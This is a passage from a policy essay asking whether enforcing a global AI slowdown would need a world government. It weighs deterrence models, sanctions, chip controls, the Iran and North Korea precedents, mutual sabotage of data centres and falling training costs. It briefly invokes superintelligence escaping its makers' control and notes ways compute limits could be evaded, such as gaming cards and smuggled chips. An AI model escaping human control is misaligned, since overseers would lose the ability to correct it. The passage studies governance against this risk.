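*Forbidden research.* None of the five existing bodies keeps a list of scientific topics that nobody in the world may teach or publish. Governments have restricted science at home, however. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen with no access to government files.

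Even without these additions, combining existing powers could create a new kind of institution, though nearly every clause may have a precedent. Each existing body has a strong power and a way for governments to escape it. Nuclear inspections are intrusive, but a country can leave the treaty. European law overrides national law, but Hungary could disobey it and Britain could leave. A country cannot easily leave the Security Council's reach, but the Council acts only when five rival powers allow it to, which is seldom. The strictest AI draft removes most of these ways out for every country except its two leaders.

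### Do states accept these bodies only because they are weak?

The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the world has mostly given global regulators the power "to scold or nudge" but not to make nations comply, so AI regulation would have to be a big exception. He thinks even a regime that limited only the most powerful AI systems would "in effect require a world government", because it would soon have to cover many nations.

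The IAEA and the OPCW establish facts, and others decide how to respond. The Montreal Protocol provides stronger powers, but it covers chemicals that had workable substitutes, which some of the companies that made them could also sell. Governments think AI might determine which country leads the world economy or wins the next war, and nobody thought that about CFCs. The protocol's success is therefore weak evidence about whether a similar treaty would work for AI.

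The Security Council and the EU are better evidence against Hanson. In 1990 the Council cut off Iraq's oil exports and then approved a war against it. The EU governs things its members value highly, such as farming, trade and competition, and most members have given up their national currencies. These countries still have their own armies, taxes and elections, so an international body can hold real power over states without being a world government.

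But neither example fully answers Hanson. The Council is global but cannot coerce the countries that matter most for AI. The EU can overrule its strongest members, but its members are neighbouring democracies that chose to join and can leave. No existing body is both worldwide and able to force a great power to give up something it badly wants. A slowdown that depended on such a body would need a power that does not yet exist, and Hanson would have good reason to call it an exception.

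But great powers have sometimes limited their most valued weapons without anyone forcing them. Scher and colleagues cite the 1991 START treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of their largest warships. Each country complied because it could check that the others were complying too. But such agreements last only as long as every party wants them to. In 2019 the United States left the 1987 missile treaty, accusing Russia of cheating, and no court or council could make either country return to it.

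Precedents are also better evidence of what is legally possible than of what governments would sign today. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, warns that comparisons with organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how much has changed. Governments now tend to stretch existing rules to cover new problems, and the United States has moved towards agreements that are not legally binding. Some recent proposals fit these trends. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, promotes a global compact on extreme AI risks, with shared definitions, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. Its "light, coordinated framework" would be much easier to sign than any of the five treaties, but it would do little to stop a government that wanted to race ahead.

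## Can a slowdown be enforced on unwilling states without a world government?

A holdout is a country that refuses to join an agreement to halt AI, or joins and then breaks it. Matthew Barnett thinks a single holdout could end a halt, and that probably only a world government could prevent this for long.

### The tax-haven argument

Tax havens survive because countries profit from undercutting each other's tax rates and no authority above them can forbid it. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett infers that states without a shared government cannot stop one another from defecting when the incentive is strong enough.

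He expects AI to be far more profitable, because in many economic models it can do people's work, so a country could expand its workforce by building machines. A world government could make such a country comply, but some nations might refuse to join, and the others might have to go to war to create it.

Barnett recalls that Bertrand Russell, a pacifist in the First World War, came to favour threatening Moscow with nuclear attack unless it accepted a world government. Russell later changed his mind, and the nuclear war he had thought inevitable did not happen. Barnett sees this as a warning about drastic remedies based on confident forecasts.

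One weakness of the tax analogy is that tax havens are a nuisance to large countries rather than a threat to their survival, so large countries have seldom used their full strength against them. They have achieved more when they applied more pressure. A 2010 American law threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the United States unless they reported their American customers' accounts, and Switzerland gave up bank secrecy it had defended for generations. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum tax for large multinationals, which lets other countries collect the difference if a haven charges less. But the United States later won its own multinationals an exemption from the main rules. Large countries can discipline small ones without a world government, though disciplining the United States is much harder.

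### Cooperation without a central authority

Political scientists have long studied how countries keep bargains that nobody can force them to keep. In *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, Axelrod (1981) studied this with a prisoner's dilemma that the same players repeat.

Suppose two countries each gain 3 points in a year when both keep a bargain, and 1 point when both break it. A country that breaks it alone gains 5. If the game lasted only one year, both would cheat. But if the victim responds by never cooperating again, the cheater gains 2 extra points once and then gets 2 fewer in every later year. Cheating does not raise a country's expected total as long as there is at least an even chance, each year, that the game will continue for another.

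Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, applied this kind of reasoning to world politics, where "anarchy" means only that there is no government above states. They argued that cooperation depends largely on how far the players' interests overlap, how much the future matters to them, and how many players there are. Governments can influence all three. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, had argued that states are more likely to cooperate when they gain little by exploiting others and lose little by being exploited.

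A pact between the United States and China would have the advantage of involving only two countries. They could also halt in small steps and check each one before taking the next, so that neither would gain much from a single betrayal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI chips, suggests judging agreements by how much the first country to cheat would improve its chance of winning the AI race. The smaller the improvement, the more stable the agreement, because the other country can abandon it too as soon as it detects the cheating.

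This theory is a good answer to the claim that states never cooperate without a ruler, but a weaker answer to Barnett, because it depends on the cheat still wanting something from the others later. A country whose AI made it stronger than everyone else combined could manage without their cooperation, so it would not suffer the losses that are supposed to deter cheating.

### When does cheating pay?

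Whether a penalty can deter a country from cheating on a halt depends on how much the country could win. Suppose it wins a prize worth V if nobody catches it in time. The chance that others catch it is p, and if they do, it gets no prize and suffers a penalty worth L. Cheating is a bad bet when (1 − p)V < pL, or equivalently when V < pL/(1 − p).

If the penalty is 10 and the chance of detection is 90%, a country can expect to gain from cheating only if the prize is worth more than 90. If the chance of detection falls to 50%, that threshold falls to 10. These figures assume that a country loses the prize when others catch it. If they can only punish it afterwards, while it keeps what it has built, the threshold is the chance of detection times the penalty, which is 9 in the first case and 5 in the second.

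| Chance of detection | Largest prize deterred if a detected cheat loses it | Largest prize deterred if a detected cheat keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 990 | 9.9 |

At high rates of detection, nearly all the deterrence comes from taking the prize away.

If the prize were worth 10,000, because superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world, the same penalty would deter a country only if the chance of detection exceeded 99.9%. Other countries could threaten something worse, but they have little left to threaten once they have cut off a country's trade and promised to bomb it. The winner might also be strong enough to ignore their threats. With a prize that large, other countries have to make the project fail, by keeping chips away from it or destroying its data centre before it succeeds.

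Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models in more detail a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. In the main example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1, and a successful secret breakout at 3.2. Because a successful breakout is only slightly better than cooperating, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter an attempt. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. On the same assumptions, cutting its chance of success to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, which is over four times the most that either country would willingly pay for.

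Gan chose these values as illustrations, and the result depends heavily on them. If a breakout were worth 320 instead of 3.2, deterring it would take a detection rate of about 99.5%.

Each side also has to detect cheating early enough to respond. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stood still, but less than six if the follower started cheating two years into the pause, because both countries keep adding chips. Voluntary cooperation would therefore break down after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would allow a cap on chip production, which should give inspectors more time.

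Winning the race may also be worth less than it seems, because the winner might lose control of its own AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose whether to race or pause, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both consider the catastrophe bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it somewhat less, they may prefer a joint pause, but each may worry that the other will cheat, a problem inspectors can help with. If they fear a rival's victory more than the catastrophe, both race.

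In another of the model's outcomes, the leading country pauses and the one behind it races, hoping to overtake. This is the holdout problem, and it depends on how the less worried government sees the risk. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a stable halt are limited now but improving as fear of AI spreads. A halt that relied on fear alone would fail if one capable government wasn't afraid.

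### Sanctions and chip controls

Advocates therefore want some way to compel holdouts. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* argues that economic sanctions may be enough, but military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* also accepts force as a last resort. It argues that even a leader who doubted the danger would probably comply if the United States, China, Russia and other powers all said they would treat a superintelligence project as a threat to their lives.

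Ordinary sanctions raise the penalty for cheating, but refusing to sell a country AI chips is more useful because it makes cheating less likely to work. PauseAI thinks the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the supply chain firmly enough to keep chips from uncooperative states.

This control may not last. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) considers how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. (He works at MIRI and is not the Barnett who makes the tax-haven argument.) He thinks the world might manage a few holdouts through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, but not if they already have enough untracked chips. A government that wants the option of halting AI therefore has reason to start tracking chips early.

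American controls on chip exports have handicapped China, but it has its own engineers and chip industry, and it has stayed close behind the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes Chinese researchers as "incredibly inventive" despite having far less computing power. A poorer country would find such an embargo much harder to overcome, especially if China helped enforce it.

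Financial pressure can work without a treaty or a police force. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that perfect verification is impossible and that a pact needs only to make cheating detectable, with consequences serious enough that complying is the rational choice. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. The task force lists countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere become wary of doing business with them. Governments often tighten their laws to get off the list. But North Korea and Iran have been on its strictest list for years.

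### North Korea

North Korea is the clearest case of a state that successfully resisted enforcement. In 1994 the United States considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon, but a war could have killed enormous numbers of people in Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. The two governments instead negotiated a freeze, which collapsed in 2002. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

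The Security Council responded with sanctions and kept tightening them until 2017, with China and Russia voting in favour. North Korea tested five more bombs in that time. Though poor and isolated, it kept its programme going until one of the powers enforcing the sanctions needed its help. By 2024 Russia was using North Korean ammunition in Ukraine, and that year it vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions.

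*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* offers some reassurance by noting that North Korea has never used its bombs, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war. This is less reassuring for AI. The world can live with a country that owns nuclear weapons and doesn't use them, but if superintelligence would escape its makers' control, as MIRI expects, it would be dangerous for even one country to build it.

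However, a country can build a bomb alone more easily than it can train a leading AI model. North Korea had its own uranium and made its first plutonium in a small reactor based on a 1950s British design. It could not make advanced AI chips, and it would need thousands of them, along with a great deal of electricity, to train a leading model. Its case is strong evidence that sanctions can fail against a determined government, but weaker evidence that an embargo would fail on something the country cannot make.

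### Iran

In 2015, before anyone had bombed it, Iran agreed with six powers to shrink its enrichment programme and allow more inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors reported that it was keeping to the limits, but the United States, the strongest party, left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. The deal therefore worked for a time without a world government.

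On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, which the United States joined. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* cites the American strikes as a precedent for enforcing a ban. Israel and the United States carried out the strikes without a world government or even the Security Council's approval.

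But the inspectors lost track of what was left. In November 2026 Iran had still not let them return to the bombed sites or explained what had happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency's latest estimate of the stock, 440.9 kilograms, is for the day the bombing began. The agency had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency admitted that 17 months later it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

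One round of bombing did not settle the matter either. Another war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were among the places hit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Council on Foreign Relations' *Is a U.S.-Iran Deal Within Reach?* reports that the conflict closed the Strait of Hormuz and caused global oil shocks. In June the United States and Iran reached an initial deal. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them.

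American attacks resumed within weeks, according to Dominican Republic Post's *US-Iran war* (2026). By November the two sides were quietly negotiating again. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) quotes Trump as calling further attacks "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress.

Iran is not known to have built a bomb, so the strikes may have achieved their main purpose so far. But this took a second war and left inspectors knowing less than before. A halt that relied on such strikes might need them repeatedly.

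A strike on an AI project could have similar results. A large data centre, like an enrichment plant, is expensive, fragile and hard to hide, but a trained model is more like the missing uranium. Peter Barnett points out that the weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a laptop, and that it may be impossible to prove that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. Bombing a data centre would therefore work much better before training finished than after.

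### Mutual sabotage between great powers

China and Russia, unlike Iran, could retaliate by destroying American cities. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a way for such powers to restrain one another. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear deterrence. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project.

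*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) proposes that states deter rivals' dangerous AI projects by threatening to attack them. The attacks would start with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. The main trigger would be fully automated AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors without people. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such attacks to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, because both come before the weapon exists. A minimal version of this deterrence would need no treaty, although they think inspections and agreed limits would make it more stable.

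Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that a state may lose nothing extra by continuing its AI programme and risking sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their point that a country that halts its programme gives up much the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged. In the worked example, the penalty L is then close to zero, so the threat would barely deter the state. The attackers would have to succeed at sabotage every time or threaten something besides the AI project.

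In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI doubts that sabotage would succeed often enough. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. Developers could resume training from an earlier copy of a damaged model. Automated research is also a dangerously late trigger for sabotage, since a rival might have very little time to notice and respond. MIRI would set the limit earlier, at advanced chip factories and large concentrations of chips, which are easier to watch and disable.

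Hendrycks and Khoja reply that data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily buried, and that most projections give rivals months or years to act after automated research begins. They also think the threat could be useful even if it didn't stop a determined state, because that state would have to spend money protecting its project and might choose less dangerous methods. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

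In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could get a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. If they are right, the case for pre-emptive attack is weaker. A country would also gain less by cheating, so ordinary penalties would be more likely to deter it.

### Self-help, hegemony or government?

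Mutual sabotage is ordinary self-help, in which each state protects itself because nobody else will. No state has to obey another, and the United States and China could attack each other's data centres on the same grounds.

A joint American and Chinese embargo on holdouts, with air strikes as a last resort, would be closer to hegemony than to world government. In a hegemony, one or a few dominant states make rules that weaker states have to follow, but they do not absorb those states. Keohane recognises in *After Hegemony* that such leadership can help create order. The arrangement would become a limited world government if a common body decided when to use force and its members had to carry out the decision. Scher and colleagues' draft does not go that far, because states could decide for themselves whether to attack a superintelligence project, though the difference might matter little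 to a country under attack.

Hegemony could probably enforce a halt on most holdouts as long as AI needed large numbers of scarce chips, but not on the United States or China. A world government would be an odd remedy, because someone would first have to defeat the great powers or get them to agree to it, and governments willing to give up their armies would surely have been willing to sign an AI treaty. The main advantage of a world government is that, once established, it could hold a country to its promise even if a new leader wanted to break it, which a treaty between great powers cannot do.

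Weaker states have often objected that powerful ones make rules for others and exempt themselves. After testing nuclear weapons in 1998, India condemned the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a kind of apartheid. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026), Iran cites security as one reason for refusing to readmit inspectors and complains that the United States has offered a reward for information about its nuclear programme.

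Some also fear that giving up a weapon invites an attack. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later Western aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that the Libyan deal had been a way to disarm the country before invading it.

The same fear could arise over AI if the enforcers kept more powerful systems than everyone else. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to dominate them. It concludes that this would be very hard if they were already confident that it would, but more promising if they were unsure. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement Scher and colleagues propose would at least hold its leading powers to the same limit as everyone else, though only the United States and China could change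 it.

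## Would cheaper AI force the institution to police everyone?

A chip embargo works only while training a dangerous model takes more chips than a holdout can hide. If training keeps getting cheaper, the institution will eventually have to watch universities, small companies and perhaps people with a few computers at home. This is the best argument for the causal claim, and it applies mainly to institutions that are meant to last. A two-year halt might end before costs had fallen far, but a thirty-year halt would have to keep working however cheap training became.

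### More countries, then more machines

Robin Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that the United States and China will soon stop being the only countries whose companies can afford to build the most powerful AI systems. Some people who want to regulate AI rely on that limit when they say a treaty between the two countries would be enough. Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the last four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. At tenfold a year, something that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 in three years. A regulator who wanted to keep control of it would have to add countries and companies every year, and later new kinds of hardware, since ordinary chips could eventually do what now takes specialised ones.

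Hanson also sees no natural boundary between AI and other software. Today's best AI systems share a recognisable structure that a law could describe, but other structures might work too. A definition broad enough to cover them all might cover most programs.

A regulator could avoid some of this by controlling only the most powerful systems at any one time. Small laboratories in 2030 could then freely build what only the leading companies can build now, which might be safe if stronger systems kept weaker ones in check. Hanson answers that if the regulator holds back the strongest systems, others will catch up and need regulating too. This is a good objection to a halt, since everyone else would approach a fixed frontier, but it is weaker against a slowdown like the one Amodei wants, because the regulator could raise the threshold as the frontier moved.

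### Human-level AI for a million dollars

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett considers how far the cost of training AI could fall. The human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts, so human-level intelligence doesn't need a data centre. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has estimated that the brain performs something like 10^15 calculations a second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so by that estimate a person becomes a competent adult on roughly 10^24 calculations. In 2023 that much computing cost about $1 million. Nobody yet knows how to train human-level AI so cheaply, but Barnett expects that somebody eventually will, and he sees little reason for the cost to stop falling there. The owner could then copy the system cheaply, perhaps onto consumer devices.

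By coincidence, Scher and colleagues' ban on training would also begin at 10^24 calculations. Their draft leaves 16 H100s unmonitored, and these could reach that limit in about two years. If Barnett is right, a small company could eventually train human-level AI on equipment it never had to register. Scher and colleagues concede that new methods could make the agreement less effective, and that models trained at the limit will become more capable, "potentially much more", as algorithms improve. The coalition's staff could lower the limit in response, but they would then have to monitor smaller clusters.

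Barnett doubts that governments could keep AI expensive for long. He thinks that if a ban made computer hardware eleven times as expensive, further progress in hardware might cancel the increase within a decade. Algorithms are even harder to control, because people improve them through small experiments and share the results in papers. Stopping that would take worldwide monitoring and a police force that suppressed what people ordinarily consider free speech, so he thinks a very long halt would plausibly require "a global police state". He would prefer even that to an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence for one was strong enough.

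### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom, who defined the singleton, had reached a similar conclusion about dangerous technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been so easy to make that anyone could destroy a city with some metal, two sheets of glass and an electric current. Governments could not keep those materials from everybody, and among billions of people a few would want to destroy a city.

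The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, including murderous ones.

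Bostrom's main remedies are preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing means watching people closely enough to stop nearly any forbidden act before it happens. Against a cheap weapon, it has to work everywhere, so Bostrom pairs it with global governance. If France could stop every bomb-maker but Belgium could not, the bomb-makers would work in Belgium. A treaty that restrained only governments would also fail, because individuals could still build the bomb from metal and glass.

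Barnett quotes a scene in which Bostrom imagines such policing. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send recordings to computers for analysis. If a computer detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and may send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom was describing what safety might require in a very vulnerable world, and he did not campaign for the tags.

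Cheaper AI would force the institution to police everyone only if a single illegal system were enough to cause a catastrophe. Police often fail to prevent crimes that are cheap to commit. In 1995 a Japanese cult made sarin, a nerve agent, and released it in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Governments still brought the Chemical Weapons Convention into force two years later, because a ban that sometimes fails can be well worth having. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, even one failure of a ban on it would be catastrophic. If the first illegal systems were dangerous but not catastrophic, ordinary law enforcement might be good enough.

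Each country could watch its own citizens under common rules, as it already does to enforce the ban on chemical weapons, so the police would not need to work for a world authority. But the other countries would need some way to deal with a government that refused to do its share. On the six tests, authority over individuals could stay national, but the arrangement would have to cover every country, let none leave, and be backed by force that no state could resist. If the great powers supplied that force themselves, the result would be hegemony over two hundred police states rather than a world government, though it might be as unpleasant to live under.

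### How fast could the price fall?

Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train today, and the institution can no longer cope once the cost has fallen a millionfold, to $1,000. That would take 6 years if the cost fell tenfold a year, and about 8 if it fell sixfold. If only hardware improves, and its price halves every two to three years, as Barnett says it has since 1945, the fall would take 20 halvings, or 40 to 60 years. For comparison, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force for 56 years.

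These rates measure different things. Hanson's tenfold figure is for the price of answers, so it tracks the cost of using AI, not of creating it. Companies lower that price partly by training small models to imitate large ones, but somebody has to train a large one first. His figure is therefore a poor guide to how soon a small group could build the first superintelligence, though a better one to how soon the group could afford to run a stolen copy.

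The sixfold rate applies to training and comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. The paper then used three families of Llama models, each with one training recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much extra compute raises capability. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 points, while better algorithms and data add 0.297 points a year. A year of progress therefore raises capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The rate rises to about ninefold if one follows the most efficient models instead of the most capable. Both figures are very uncertain because the three families gave quite different answers. The full range for the sixfold estimate runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

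Some estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) follows the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and finds that the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. An older estimate of threefold a year covered 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. A reader of the MIRI post objected that the result depends on a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, whose developers probably used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Such models are easy to match with less compute. The higher figure is still useful, because a regulator has to worry about how soon others can match a dangerous system, however wastefully its first developer built it. But developers catch up partly by learning from existing systems, and they couldn't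 do this with superintelligence if nobody had built one.

The newest evidence comes from Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 calculations to train. A user of the forum LessWrong called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the very strongest models to have taken more.

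A run of 10^26 calculations would still occupy about 6,300 H100s for a year at half their rated speed, which is far more than anyone could run in a garage. A government might do it in secret, though, since even Scher and colleagues' lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China is about 16 times the 6,300 needed.

Progress may also be slower for small training runs, because many improvements help large runs more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique makes a run of 10^25 calculations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times as efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured progress on small runs directly. They trained models with the published methods and data of different years from 2019 to 2025, using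 at most 10^19 calculations each. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, or slightly less than twice as efficient each year. They tested only pretraining and used fairly easy questions, so their result probably leaves out some recent progress.

| What gets cheaper | Rate | Years for a millionfold fall |
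|---|---|---|
| Training compute needed to match earlier models | 16- to 60-fold a year | 3½ to 5 |
| Answers to hard questions | Tenfold a year | 6 |
| Training compute needed for a given capability | Sixfold a year | About 8 |
| Small pretraining runs | Just under twofold a year | About 22 |
| Computer hardware | Halves every two to three years | 40 to 60 |

Improvements in hardware and algorithms multiply, so adding cheaper hardware to the sixfold rate shortens 8 years to just under 7.

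### Would a halt slow the fall?

All these rates come from years when companies kept increasing their spending on research. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which take compute, so limits on compute should slow progress in algorithms too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) include this effect in their forecasts in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

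Cutting research compute could slow software progress a lot. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, times research compute to the power 0.45. Suppose a halt cut research compute a hundredfold and left the number of researchers unchanged. Progress would run at about an eighth of its old speed, because 100^0.45 is about 8. The compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 1.25 a year, instead of 6. A millionfold fall would take about 60 years.

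But research labour in this formula includes AI, and the strictest draft would let owners keep running existing models, which already do much of the work of AI research. If those models multiplied research labour tenfold, progress would recover to nearly half its old speed, and the millionfold fall would take about 17 years. The formula describes research at a leading company, so it is only a rough guide to the effects of such a drastic cut. A chip shortage also gives people more reason to look for methods that need fewer chips, as Chinese researchers have done under American export controls.

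Hardware would also improve more slowly if the institution capped chip production and banned research on better AI chips. It could not easily do the same for the ordinary chips in phones and games consoles. About 80 of the best gaming cards of 2025 match 16 H100s in raw speed, so if the limits covered only AI chips, people could still build a cluster from gaming cards.

### Stopping before AI gets cheap

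Many advocates of a halt don't need it to last until training costs $1,000. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic, considers how long a pause could last if an illegal project continued with a fraction of the leader's compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. At the newer rate of sixfold a year, those times fall to about 15 months and two and a half years.

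Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing disaster for at least a few years, and perhaps for "decently longer". The coalition could tighten its limits on compute as algorithms improved. He expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable for safety research, but suspects algorithmic progress could defeat a pause lasting decades. If he is right, a short pause would end before its inspectors had to deal with the cheap AI that worries Hanson and Barnett.

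The AI Futures Project's plan is more ambitious, since it would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to a commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the project expects the treaty to fall apart eventually, and wants a slowdown mainly so that alignment research can outpace other AI research. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes what could go wrong before then. Companies would have to publish new algorithms, and a consortium of governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. Chips and forbidden techniques would therefore accumulate during the 2030s, and more and more companies and countries would have enough of both. A single defector could use them all at once and might have superintelligence within a week. In its suggestions for further work on *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project accepts that a version that mainly limited compute would be easier to enforce.

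### Policing researchers instead of computers

An institution can delay having to monitor everyone's computers by restricting research, as the strictest draft would, but then it has to monitor researchers from the start. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcing such limits within one country, because governments already outlaw some research on dangerous viruses and chemical weapons. He thinks it is much harder to check that a rival government isn't doing secret research. A small team with good ideas is much easier to hide than a data centre.

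He writes that to be highly confident nobody anywhere was running such a project, governments would need a surveillance system that "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself", and much scarier than one that monitored chips. He also worries about power becoming concentrated in whoever ran it.

The number of people to watch would also grow. Inspectors might manage to track the 5,000 or so researchers at today's top AI companies, but as experiments got cheaper, more people could do useful ones, and existing models could help people with little technical training. If most of the gains at small scale come from better data, as Patel and Han's findings suggest, a research ban might also have to cover people who collect and filter text, many of whom have nothing to do with superintelligence.

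### How long could each institution last?

The table assumes that a dangerous model would take 10^28 calculations with today's methods, a hundred times the limit that most of this year's Claude models stayed under. A register of large clusters stops being enough when better methods reduce this to 10^24 calculations, which unmonitored chips could complete. The starting figure is a guess, and each further factor of 100 would delay that point by about two and a half years at the sixfold rate. The table also assumes that the next contender outside a US–China pact has between 1% and 10% of the leaders' compute. For the strictest draft, it uses Tadepalli's formula with the same hundredfold cut in research compute.

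| Institution | What makes its reach too small | When | What it would have to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China pact that leaves out other countries | Another country catches up | 1 to 5 years | Persuade or force other countries to join |
| Worldwide cap on compute, with no limits on research | A dangerous run fits on unmonitored chips | About 5 years at sixfold a year, or 8 at threefold | Monitor small clusters and gaming cards |
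| Strictest draft, with limits on research and chips | A dangerous run fits on unmonitored chips | About 12 years if AI multiplies research labour tenfold, or 40 if it doesn't | Watch more researchers, then smaller clusters |
| Slowdown with a rising threshold | Systems below the threshold turn out to be dangerous | No fixed date | Stop raising the threshold, which would turn it into a halt |
| Framework convention with no binding limits | Nothing, because it restricts nothing | No fixed date | Agree on protocols |

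Once a worldwide cap began to fail, inspectors would have to expand their work quickly. To keep forbidding the same capabilities, the coalition would have to divide a cap of 10^24 FLOP by six every year. After five years the cap would be about 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can reach in roughly three days. Governments would then have to license individual chips and check on their owners.

A limit based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, would not need such constant adjustment, because it stays tied to what the model can do, however little compute its developer used. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies pace themselves partly by this measure. But Kaplan points out that it does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific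 problems. Inspectors would also need access to a model to measure its loss, so the limit could restrain companies that let inspectors in but could not help find a hidden project.

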